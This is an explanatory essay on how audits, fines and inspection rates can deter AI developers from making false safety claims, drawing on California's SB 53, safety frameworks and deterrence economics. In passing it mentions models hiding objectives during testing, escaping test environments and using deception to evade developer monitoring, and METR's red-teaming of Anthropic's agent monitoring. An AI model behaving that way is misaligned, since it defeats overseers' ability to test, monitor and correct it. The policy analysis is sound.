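# The economics of deterring false AI safety claims with audits and penalties

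## What is a false AI safety claim, and who could catch one?

Companies that build the most capable AI models make public statements about safety. A developer may say that it tested whether a new model could help with biological weapons before releasing it, or that it monitors how its own staff use the model. Customers, insurers and governments rely on such statements but can rarely check them. A *false safety claim* is an untrue or misleading statement about what a developer did for safety or how much risk its models carry, whether made knowingly or carelessly.

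Economists have long studied how the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty affect whether breaking a rule is worthwhile. A developer that skips a test but reports having run it saves time and money, but an auditor might find out, and a state might then impose a fine. How well that threat deters false claims depends on exactly what developers claim and who could discover that a claim is wrong.

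### Safety frameworks

Most safety claims refer to a *safety framework*, a document setting out how a developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such documents in 2023, and the first appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six more companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed the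 commitments of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit but not yet produced a framework.

A typical framework sets thresholds. The developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, promises to test for it at set times, and commits to protective steps if the tests find it. OpenAI, for instance, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve documents, and conditions for halting development in eight.

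These were voluntary promises at first. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required every *large frontier developer* to publish a framework and comply with it. The term covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) notes that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. A developer can therefore break the law by breaking its own promise, but many promises are too vague to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found that vague wording makes it difficult to determine whether companies have kept their commitments. By its scoring, a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would get 54%, three times the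 median. In its framework, xAI describes metrics and procedures that it "may utilize", and nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way.

### Process claims and output claims

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, along with the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Most claims in these documents fall into four categories.

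| Claim | What would show it to be false | Who holds that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran a required test | No record of the test, or a record of a later or weaker one | The developer |
| The model did not cross a threshold | A retest that finds the ability, or internal results that the developer left out | Outsiders with access to the model, and the developer |
| The company monitored internal use | Gaps in the logs, or alerts that nobody read | The developer |
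| The company followed its framework | Any of the above, or an approval that never took place | Mostly the developer |

The claim that a model stayed below a threshold is largely an *output claim*, a statement about how the model behaves. The other claims are *process claims*, statements about what the developer did inside the company.

Anyone with access to a model can test an output claim by giving the model similar tasks and comparing the results. But Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that testing can show that a model has some ability, but not that it lacks a hidden objective, because a model that conceals an objective during the test leaves the same record as a model without one. Access is also limited, because developers use some of their most capable models internally before releasing them, or without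 ever releasing them.

Retesting a model usually cannot verify a process claim, which is a claim about what the developer did. A retest in May cannot show whether the developer ran its own test in March. Public documents seldom help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that they rarely give the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail for a reader to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), the people who carry out a safety framework know things that essentially no one else does, not even the company's own senior managers and board. To settle the matter, a reviewer would need internal reports, interviews with staff, and access to the monitoring systems and code.

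*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such access can yield. Once Anthropic had given him the access he needed, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

The same reviewer might also be asked whether the framework is any good. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a *compliance review*, which checks whether the company does what it promised in its framework, from an *adequacy review*, which checks whether doing so would be enough to contain the risk. A company that truthfully says it followed a weak framework has not made a false claim, even though relying on that framework may be dangerous.

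### Trust but verify

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill on AI safety and asked a group of academics for advice. The group proposed a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The state would draw on AI companies' expertise and require them to publish information about their systems, but it would also build independent ways to verify that information. For verification, the group named whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and the reporting of harmful incidents.

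Much of the evidence behind the motto is historical. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with considerable accuracy, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that transparency alone is insufficient. Both cases concern the harm a product does, so they apply to process claims only by analogy. The analogy probably overstates how much outsiders can check in AI, because independent scientists could study smokers, but nobody outside a developer can study a test that the developer may never have run.

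Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify what they claim. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance. The two readings are compatible because California can investigate once it suspects something, but no official or auditor has to check compliance at regular intervals.

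### Four routes to discovery

A scheduled audit, an official investigation, an incident or an insider can expose a false process claim. At the end of 2026, California law covered all of these except the scheduled audit.

Scheduled audits are the only one of these routes that does not wait for something to go wrong or for someone to come forward. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first such requirement, an annual compliance audit by an independent third party. California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the Illinois requirement does not begin until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Until then, regular audits in the United States depend on the companies' own initiative. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had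 committed to commissioning outside compliance reviews.

Official investigators can obtain the internal records needed to check a process claim by issuing subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. But they need a reason to start an investigation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expected it to come from press reports, whistleblowers' tips or the suspicions of California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53. Watchdog groups supply some of this information. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported an accusation by one such group, the Midas Project, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. Comparing a company's promises with its publications in this way can reveal that a document is missing, but not that a published document describes a test nobody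 ran.

An incident can publicly contradict a claim, as when a model escapes from a test environment that its developer had called secure. SB 53 requires developers to notify the Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists several kinds, including a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to evade its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The notice must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. It need not include what the developer had earlier told the public, so an investigator has to make that comparison afterwards, as in California's suit against OpenAI. The state alleges both deception and a thin response to its subpoenas (Smalley, 2026, *California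 sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). When an incident is what exposes a false claim, the harm may come first. Incidents also miss some false claims. If a developer falsely claims to have run a test and the model causes no trouble, no incident will expose the claim.

Employees are the most likely to know that a safety claim is false. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, they may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Developers must also give staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents a yearly notice of their rights, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). However, Winshell (2025)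 reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics of the industry wanted. An employee who sees only one team's work also may not know whether another team ran its tests.

### What the developer weighs

Six quantities describe the developer's position. The *audit probability*, a, is the chance that an auditor or inspector checks a given claim. In 2026 it was zero for scheduled audits under US state law. The *detection rate*, d, is the chance that a check exposes a false claim. It should be higher for a reviewer who reads logs and interviews staff than for one who reads only what the company has published. The *sanction probability*, s, is the chance that a penalty follows detection. A penalty is not certain, because a prosecutor may decline the case or a court may accept the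 company's defence.

The *overall probability*, p, is the chance that a false claim ends in a penalty by any route. It includes the chance from audits, which depends on a, d and s, and the chances from investigations, incidents and insiders. The *gain*, G, is the money the developer saves or makes by the false claim, perhaps the cost of a test it did not run or the revenue from an earlier release. The *fine*, F, is what it pays if a court penalises it. A developer that cares only about money will compare the gain with the *expected penalty*, which is the fine multiplied by the overall probability.

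### Lapsed, careless and deliberate falsehoods

That comparison presupposes someone in the company who knows that the claim is false. Often there may be no such person.

A claim can be true on the day of publication and false a month later because the developer has since altered the model or dropped the practice. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an auditor's accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes on a strict reading, and 30% on a lenient one. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact rates deserve some caution. Zhu also found nine occasions on which a developer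 replaced a file with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label, a finding that hardly depends on the coding. A developer can therefore leave the sentence "we follow our framework" on its website while the meaning of that sentence changes. A fine for making a false statement would not apply, since the statement was true when the developer made it. The penalty has to be for failing to correct the statement, and an audit helps only if it takes place after the statement has become false.

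A careless misstatement is false from the start, though the person who makes it believes it. Suppose a manager states in a signed report that all tests are complete, relying on a colleague who has not asked the team responsible. Nobody decided to lie, so a penalty can deter this kind of misstatement only by changing how much the company spends on checking its statements before it publishes them. The company's gain is the money it saved by not checking. SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a careless misstatement made in good faith can be fined only if it was unreasonable. Punishing honest errors more harshly could lead developers to avoid mistakes by saying less or by being vaguer.

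Weighing the gain against the expected penalty best describes deliberate lies, because the liar knows the truth and chooses to say something else. But a liar can also lower the chance of being caught. For example, an employee who knows that a test never took place can write the report so that a reviewer notices nothing. A larger fine makes lying more expensive, but it also gives the liar more reason to hide the lie.

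## When does a false claim pay?

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way of weighing a gain against a penalty in *Crime and Punishment*, a 1968 essay reprinted in 1974. Becker (1974) argued that some people become criminals because their benefits and costs, rather than their basic motives, differ from other people's. He assumed that a person commits an offence when it brings more *expected utility* (the total value to that person of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability) than any other use of the same time and resources. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as murder and robbery, and later economists have adapted it to companies.

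### The deterrence condition

The simplest model assumes a *risk-neutral* company, which cares about how much money it makes on average, not how uncertain the amount is. If the company lies, it keeps the gain, G, and with probability p pays a fine, F, so on average it makes G − p × F. If it tells the truth, it gets no gain and pays no fine. It will lie if G is greater than p × F, so the fine must be greater than G / p to deter it.

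Suppose a developer claims to have run a required test that it never ran. Skipping the test saved money and let the developer release its model earlier, for a total gain of $20 million. If the overall probability of a penalty is 10%, the fine has to exceed $200 million to deter the false claim. At exactly $200 million, the developer would do equally well by lying or telling the truth.

No amount of auditing can make up for a fine that is smaller than the gain. The probability of being caught cannot exceed 100%, so the expected penalty cannot exceed the fine. If a false claim earned a developer $20 million and the law capped the fine at $10 million, the developer would come out $10 million ahead even if it knew the state would catch it.

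### How audits and other routes combine

The probability that audits alone lead to a penalty for a false claim is a × d × s. Suppose auditors check half of all claims (a = 0.5), a check exposes a false claim 40% of the time (d = 0.4), and half of exposed claims lead to a penalty (s = 0.5). The probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%.

Because the three numbers multiply, a low value for one limits the effect of raising the others. If the auditors in this example checked every claim, the probability would rise only to 20%, and the fine would still have to exceed $100 million. Improving the audits would help as much as doing more of them, since raising the detection rate from 40% to 80% also doubles the probability.

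Investigations, incidents and insiders can expose the same claim. The developer escapes only if every route fails, so the overall probability is

p = 1 − (1 − p from audits) × (1 − p from other routes).

If the other routes have a 5% chance of leading to a penalty, the overall probability is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. Adding the 10% chance from audits to the 5% would give 15%, which counts twice the cases in which both would have led to a penalty. The fine now has to exceed about $138 million. Without audits, the probability would be 5% and the fine would have to exceed $400 million.

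The formula assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently, which may overstate the chance of detection. An employee who forges a test record could fool both the auditor and the state's investigator. If the other routes catch only lies that audits would also catch, the overall probability stays at 10%.

### Becker's case for rare checks and large fines

Many combinations of probability and fine produce the same expected penalty. The table shows three for the invented developer. It also shows the cost of the audits, assuming that 100 developers make such a claim each year, each audit costs $500,000, and every audit of a false claim leads to a fine.

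| Probability of a penalty | Fine | Expected penalty | Yearly cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| 1% | $2 billion | $20 million | $0.5 million |

The three rows are equivalent to a risk-neutral developer, and in each of them a slightly larger fine would deter it from making a false claim. But the state would spend only a fiftieth as much in the last row as in the first.

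Becker generalised this reasoning. He measured society's loss from crime as the sum of the net damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the social cost of punishing them. Prison has a high social cost because someone must pay for guards and buildings. A fine costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it, since the state receives what the offender pays. If offenders are risk-neutral, lowering the probability of conviction and raising the punishment by the same proportion leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money on enforcement. The loss is therefore smallest when the probability is close to zero and the punishment is very large. Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely while catching relatively few offenders.

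### Why very large fines fail

A company cannot pay more than it has. If the invented developer were worth $500 million, a fine of $2 billion would cost it only $500 million, and a 1% chance of losing that amount has an expected cost of $5 million, so lying would pay. To deter a company of that size, the probability of a fine has to exceed 4%, however large the fine is on paper. Legal caps, such as those in US state laws on AI, also limit the fine, and once it has reached its maximum, only a higher probability of a fine can deter false claims.

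A very harsh penalty can also make punishment less likely because, as Becker acknowledged, judges and juries may be unwilling to convict. If courts imposed a $2 billion fine for one skipped test only half as often as the table assumes, the expected penalty would fall from $20 million to $10 million.

A *risk-averse* company would pay to avoid uncertainty. It fears a 1% chance of losing $2 billion more than a 50% chance of losing $40 million, so rare, enormous fines would deter it even better than the simple model predicts, as Becker pointed out. But such fines would also frighten truthful developers, which might spend heavily on lawyers or publish as little as they can.

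Other companies may be more willing to gamble. Either fine might bankrupt a developer that will run out of money unless it releases its model soon, so the larger fine adds little deterrence. Such a developer will respond mainly to the probability of being fined. Judges have long believed that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, but in Becker's model this is true only for offenders who prefer risk.

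The model so far also assumes that truthful developers are never fined. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, observed that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it narrows the difference between the penalties the guilty and the innocent can expect. Ivan Png made the same point formally in *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986). Let q be the chance that a truthful developer is fined. A developer then receives G − p × F on average if it lies and −q × F if it tells the truth, so honesty is more profitable only if (p − q) × F is greater than G. With p at 10% and q at 2%, the fine needed to deter the invented developer rises from $200 million to $250 million. A truthful developer would then lose $5 million on average for each claim it made.

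Becker's preferred mix of rare audits and large fines makes these mistakes worse. Suppose the state audits a tenth as often, so that p falls to 1% and q to 0.2%. The fine must then exceed $2.5 billion to deter a false claim. A truthful developer still loses $5 million on average, but now faces a one in 500 chance of a fine that could destroy it.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models this choice for a firm that audits applicants, some of whom cheat, using a check that sometimes flags honest ones. The firm can keep the expected penalty the same with either more audits or heavier penalties. Heavier penalties with fewer audits hit fewer honest applicants, but the harm to each grows faster than the penalty, so total harm rises. A firm that does not bear this harm chooses severe penalties and few audits, while a planner who takes it into account audits more and penalises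 less.

In that model, too, more audits are not always better. Once audits are frequent enough to deter cheats, adding more only flags more honest applicants, and qualified applicants eventually stop applying.

Stigler raised the separate problem of *marginal deterrence*, which requires that an offender always have more to lose by committing a worse offence. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, nothing discourages him from stealing $5,000 instead. A flat fine for false safety claims would have the same problem. If the probability of being fined is 10%, a flat fine of $250 million has an expected cost of $25 million, which is enough to deter a developer from lying about one test to gain $20 million. But a developer that gained $100 million by lying about five tests in one report would still profit. Stigler concluded that expected penalties should rise with expected gains. He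 added that the state normally pursues larger offences more tenaciously, so the probability of being fined should rise as well as the fine.

Repeated lying also carries more risk than a single lie. If each offence has probability p of leading to a conviction, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A developer that sends the state four false reports a year, each with a 10% chance of a penalty, has a 34% chance of paying at least one fine. Stigler inferred that criminals have a strong incentive to offend rarely and for large sums. A calculating developer would tell the truth about most tests and lie only when a test could delay a valuable release.

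### Should the fine follow the harm or the gain?

Becker counted an offender's gain as part of society's gain. This makes sense for conduct that has some social value, such as running a factory that pollutes. If the factory's output is worth more than the damage, society is better off when it keeps running and pays for the damage. The fine should then equal the harm divided by p, the probability of being caught, so that on average the factory pays for the harm it does.

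The economists Polinsky and Shavell add the cost of imposing a fine to the fine itself. In their example, a polluter causes $10,000 of harm, the state detects half of such polluters, and imposing a fine costs $3,000. The best fine is $23,000, which is twice the harm ($20,000) plus the $3,000 cost. Shavell (1997) argues in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* that charging companies for the full harm leads them to take appropriate care and makes their prices reflect what their products cost society.

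Stigler doubted that illicit gains deserve any weight, and asked what evidence there was that society places a positive value on the satisfaction someone gets from murder or arson. A developer that falsely claims to have run a safety test does save real resources by skipping it, and an earlier release may benefit users, but the developer could have had those savings while admitting that it skipped the test. If the admission would have driven away customers or brought in a regulator, then the lie gained the developer the trust of people who would have acted differently had they known. Society has no reason to allow that deception in return for a fine of any size. The fine should therefore make the lie unprofitable, so it should exceed the gain divided by p.

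Robert Cooter, a law professor at Berkeley, gave a more general test in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984; summarised in the magazine *Regulation*, 1985). A *price* is money that someone pays for doing what the law permits, while a *sanction* is a penalty for doing what it forbids. Officials should use a price when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is best. They should use a sanction when they know how people ought to behave but cannot measure the harm in each case. False safety claims fit the second description. Officials know that a developer should report its test results accurately, but they cannot measure the harm from each false claim. Most false claims probably cause no harm, and a few might contribute to a disaster too large for any fine to cover.

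Sanctions also affect behaviour differently from prices. The cost of a priced activity rises gradually, whereas a sanction makes the cost jump as soon as someone crosses the legal line. The jump is usually more than enough to deter, so most people stay on the permitted side, and moderate changes in the sanction's size or frequency make little difference to them. They respond much more to where the line is. AI developers partly draw that line themselves when they word their safety frameworks, and if they make a promise too vague to break, raising the fine has no effect on it.

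### Deliberate lies and honest errors

In *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, Cooter (1999) argues that penalties for forbidden acts should be based on the wrongdoer's gain rather than the victim's loss. Taking away the gain would leave the wrongdoer no better off, but only if the court did so every time. If the state caught the hypothetical developer 10% of the time and took back only the $20 million it gained, lying would cost the developer $2 million on average.

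Cooter's remedy for fraud and self-seeking by firms is the *rule of the reciprocal*, which divides damages by the probability of liability. In his example, a victim suffers $10,000 of harm, the court holds the wrongdoer liable half the time, and obeying the law would cost the wrongdoer $6,000. Ordinary damages cost the wrongdoer $5,000 on average, so breaking the law saves $1,000. Doubling the damages to $20,000 raises the average cost to $10,000, which makes obeying the law cheaper.

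The fine in that example is a multiple of the harm. A fine based on the gain would need to be only slightly more than $12,000, the $6,000 saved divided by one half. For safety claims, the gain is also easier to establish, because a company's budgets and release plans can show roughly what it saved by skipping a test, while the harm may never occur. But nobody can know exactly how much an earlier release was worth, so a cautious court would have to set the fine above its best guess.

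The multiplier should depend on how easily the lie could stay hidden. Cooter would not have multiplied damages for the *Exxon Valdez*, the oil tanker that ran aground in Alaska in 1989, because the company could not have expected the accident to go unnoticed. By the same reasoning, the multiplier should be much larger for a false claim about a test whose absence nobody outside the company would notice than for a claim that events will almost certainly contradict.

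Honest errors need different treatment, because a penalty can change only how carefully people check. Cooter calls such errors lapses and argues that the wrongdoer should pay compensation equal to the harm. Larger payments would lead people to spend too much on avoiding mistakes.

The remaining difficulty is measuring the harm. For losses that money cannot compensate, such as a child's death, Cooter calculates liability from the care that society expects. If people should spend $100 to reduce the risk of a death by 0.0001, then liability should be $100 divided by 0.0001, or $1 million. A person facing that liability would find the precaution just worth taking.

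The same method can be used to set a fine for careless safety claims. Suppose a reasonable developer would spend $200,000 checking a report before signing it, and the checks would reduce the chance of a false statement by ten percentage points. If every false statement were penalized, a fine of $2 million would be enough to make checking worthwhile. If only one in ten were, the fine would have to be $20 million. At the same 10% probability of a penalty, deterring the lie about the skipped test required a fine of more than $200 million. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two fines will usually be wide, because checking a report costs far less than running the tests it describes.

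A single fine for lying and carelessness would either fail to deter liars or punish careless developers far too heavily. Cooter noted in *Prices and Sanctions* that sanctions usually do vary with the offender's state of mind. But a much lower fine for carelessness gives liars a reason to present their lies as oversights. The state then has to prove what particular employees knew, and each failure to prove it lowers the probability of the larger fine.

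### Companies and their managers

The analysis so far treats a company as one person who collects the gain and pays the fine. But a manager at the hypothetical developer might receive a $1 million bonus for releasing the model on time, and might lose a job worth $3 million in future pay if the state uncovered the lie. If the chance of that is 10%, the lie costs the manager $300,000 on average and brings in $1 million. The manager will therefore lie even if the company faces a $250 million fine, which would make the company lose money on the lie on average.

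Many legal scholars see a serious problem with fining companies for false statements. Amanda Rose, writing for the Heritage Foundation, notes that shareholders ultimately bear such fines, so the fines can work only by pushing shareholders to control their managers. She reports that most scholars think managers of public companies commit securities fraud mainly to hide their own poor performance. The institutions that own most US public stock are among the main victims of that fraud and already have reason to prevent it. *Vicarious Liability for Managerial Myopia* (Spindler 2017) describes an influential line of work, begun by Jennifer Arlen and William Carney in 1992, in which scholars argue that fining the firm is inefficient when managers and shareholders have different interests.

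James Spindler argues that shareholders often benefit from false statements too. In his model in *Vicarious Liability for Bad Corporate Governance* (2011), managers misreport even though they aim only to maximise what shareholders receive, and holding the firm liable can deter them. His 2017 model adds short-sighted managers. Paying them in shares makes them work harder but also misreport more. Spindler finds that if fines on the firm are too low, shareholders will pay managers this way even when the extra output does not justify the extra misreporting. If fines are set correctly, shareholders will do so only when society gains more than it loses.

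The reply is stronger for AI safety claims than for securities fraud. A developer that releases its model early keeps most of the gain, which benefits its shareholders. A false safety claim mostly puts customers and the public at risk, so shareholders have less reason of their own to prevent it. If the fine is below G divided by p, shareholders are better off when managers lie. A fine above that level gives shareholders a reason to stop the lying, though they can't always do so.

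Arlen (2012), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, finds that for most important crimes the best structure of corporate liability differs from the one Becker's model recommends for individuals. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) considers liability for companies and individuals together, and holds that sanctions on a company must be large enough to stop it profiting from its employees' misconduct. According to *Profitable Misconduct* (2026), existing enforcement often fails to deter companies from breaking the law.

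Personal penalties reach the limit of what the offender can pay sooner than corporate ones do. With a 10% chance of discovery, deterring the manager with the $1 million bonus would take a penalty of more than $10 million, which few employees could pay. The company can reduce the manager's gain instead, for instance by not tying bonuses to the release date.

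## How often must an auditor look?

In the running example, a fine of just over $200 million deters the developer if the overall probability of a penalty is 10%. Audits are one way to reach that probability, but each one costs money, so a regulator wants to know the smallest number that is enough. Lenders, insurers and tax collectors face the same problem. The borrower, policyholder or taxpayer knows the facts, while the lender, insurer or tax collector can learn them only by paying for a check. Economists call this *costly state verification*.

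### Checking only some reports

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considered a firm that raises money from an outside investor for a project. Only the firm sees what the project earns, unless it pays for an audit that reveals the earnings to the investor. Before the project starts, the two agree on what the firm will pay the investor and which earnings reports will lead to an audit.

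If the firm owed more after a good year than after a fair one, and neither report was audited, it would always report a fair year. The firm must therefore owe the same amount whenever there is no audit, and it can owe less only after an audit. Townsend showed that the best contract of this kind calls for an audit only when earnings fall below a certain level. In an ordinary loan, for example, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender investigates only if the borrower says it cannot pay. Insurance with a deductible is similar, since small losses lead to no claim and no investigation. Douglas Gale and Martin Hellwig also arrived at the standard loan in 1985, in a version where the lender takes everything a defaulting borrower has left.

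The saving can be large. If five borrowers in a hundred default, the lender pays for five audits instead of a hundred. It doesn't need to audit the other 95, because none of them could have paid less without triggering an audit.

### Why random checks do better

A lender can deter false reports of low earnings without auditing every such report. Suppose a firm has earned either $10 million or $30 million, and owes $5 million in the first case and $20 million in the second. If it earned $30 million and says so, it keeps $10 million. If it claims to have earned only $10 million, it keeps $25 million when the lender doesn't audit and loses everything when the lender does. If the lender audits 60% of low reports, lying leaves the firm with 40% of $25 million on average, which is also $10 million. Any higher rate makes honesty more profitable for a risk-neutral firm, so the lender can skip almost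 40% of the audits.

Townsend proved the general point later in the same paper. When the lender audits every low report, a firm with high earnings strictly prefers to tell the truth, so the lender can audit slightly less often and the firm will still be truthful. He noted that bank examiners already timed their visits somewhat randomly.

Border and Sobel (*Samurai Accountant*, 1987) worked out the best random audits for someone extracting money from people whose wealth is hidden, such as a tax collector or brigands demanding tribute from a village. They found that the chance of an audit should fall as reported wealth rises. The highest report needs no audit, since nobody gains by pretending to be richer.

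They also found that people who pass an audit should get a rebate. Suppose the tax collector raises the tax on people it does not audit and lowers it for people who pass an audit, so that honest taxpayers pay the same on average. A liar who escapes an audit pays the higher tax and never qualifies for the rebate. This makes lying less attractive, so the collector needs fewer audits.

Border and Sobel assumed risk-neutral taxpayers. In work published in 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied risk-averse taxpayers and also concluded that audits should be random. These models share two assumptions that matter for AI safety claims: an audit always reveals the truth, and the auditor carries out the audits it announced.

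### When every developer reports compliance

Borrowers gain by falsely reporting bad news, but few of them report any. AI developers gain by falsely reporting good news, which nearly all of them report, so a much larger share of their reports is suspect. If 97 out of 100 developers say they followed their safety frameworks, an auditor can safely ignore the three that admit they did not, but any of the other 97 reports could contain a profitable lie.

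Random checks still help, and the deterrence condition shows how many the auditor needs. If every exposed lie leads to a fine and no other route to discovery exists, the overall probability is a × d, and honesty pays when

a > G / (d × F).

If the gain from a false claim is $20 million, the fine is $200 million and an audit detects a false claim 80% of the time, the auditor must check more than 12.5% of claims to deter false ones.

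The auditor could check even fewer reports if reports came in grades. Suppose a developer had to state that it ran the required tests in full, ran a shortened version, or ran none. For a developer that ran none, falsely claiming the full tests might be worth $20 million. Falsely claiming the shortened version might be worth $8 million, because customers and regulators would find it less reassuring. The auditor would then need to check just over 12.5% of reports claiming the full tests, just over 5% of those claiming the shortened version, and none of those admitting to no tests. If half of developers claimed the full tests and half the shortened version, the average rate would be about 8.75%, which is 30% lower than checking 12.5% of all reports. This works only if the regulator writes the grades, because developers that choose their own wording can make a shortened test sound like a full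 one.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses audits of this kind for welfare benefits and loans, where people who claim to be in a better category receive more. Its method sets audit rates so that the most tempting false claims are all equally profitable. Auditing one of these claims more often would be wasteful, because liars would switch to another.

Their simplest example has two categories, worth $1 and $2, and a $4 penalty for a false claim to the higher one. A person who belongs in the lower category gets $1 by telling the truth and an average of $2 minus $4 times the audit rate by lying. Everyone in that category lies if the audit rate is below one quarter, and nobody does if it is above. An audit programme that is slightly too small can therefore fail completely. In the running example with 100 developers, 13 audits would be enough to deter false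 claims. With ten audits, the expected penalty would be $16 million, and every developer could profit by lying.

Das and colleagues assume that the auditor knows what each false claim is worth and how many people belong in each category, that an audit always exposes a false claim, and that no single person's report noticeably changes the overall pattern. The last assumption fits benefit claimants much better than it fits the dozen or so developers with safety frameworks. Developers also differ in what they would gain by lying, so a small cut in audits would probably tempt only a few of them. But the auditor in this model only has to show that a claim was false, not what the true answer was. This makes the model easier to apply to safety tests, because a missing record can discredit a report without revealing what the developer did instead.

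### The inspection game

In all these models the auditor announces an audit rate and keeps to it. But many inspectors decide as they go, and check more when they expect to find something. In the *inspection game*, which describes this situation, the developer chooses whether to lie and the inspector chooses whether to check, and neither sees the other's choice first.

A check costs c, and exposing a false claim is worth B to the inspector. B might include the harm prevented and the credit the agency receives. The table gives each side's average payoff.

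| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer lies | Developer: G − dF. Inspector: dB − c | Developer: G. Inspector: 0 |
| Developer tells the truth | Developer: 0. Inspector: −c | Developer: 0. Inspector: 0 |

Suppose a lie loses money if the inspector is certain to check (dF > G), and checking a known liar is worthwhile (dB > c). Then neither side can settle on one choice. If the inspector always checked, the developer would tell the truth. The inspector would then save money by not checking, so the developer would start to lie, and the inspector would go back to checking.

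The only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side acts unpredictably and neither can do better by changing how often it does so. The developer must be indifferent between lying and honesty. Lying brings G − a × d × F on average and honesty brings nothing, so the audit rate has to be

a = G / (dF).

The inspector must also be indifferent. If a share L of claims is false, a check brings L × d × B − c on average and not checking brings nothing, so the rate of lying has to be

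L = c / (dB).

Suppose a thorough check costs $2 million and exposing a false claim is worth $50 million to the inspector. With the other numbers unchanged, the inspector checks $20 million / (0.8 × $200 million) = 12.5% of claims, and developers lie in $2 million / (0.8 × $50 million) = 5% of them. The equilibrium can also mean that one claim in twenty across the industry is false, without anyone choosing at random.

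If the legislature doubles the fine to $400 million, the audit rate falls by half, to 6.25%, but the rate of lying stays at 5%, because the fine does not appear in the formula for L. Each audit deters developers more when the fine is larger, so the inspector audits less often, as it can do without making lying worthwhile.

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument in 1989, and it has become known as the paradox of penalties. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the mistake Tsebelis wanted to expose, which he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. A driver who asks "What is the probability of being caught?" makes this mistake by assuming that police behaviour does not depend on what drivers do.

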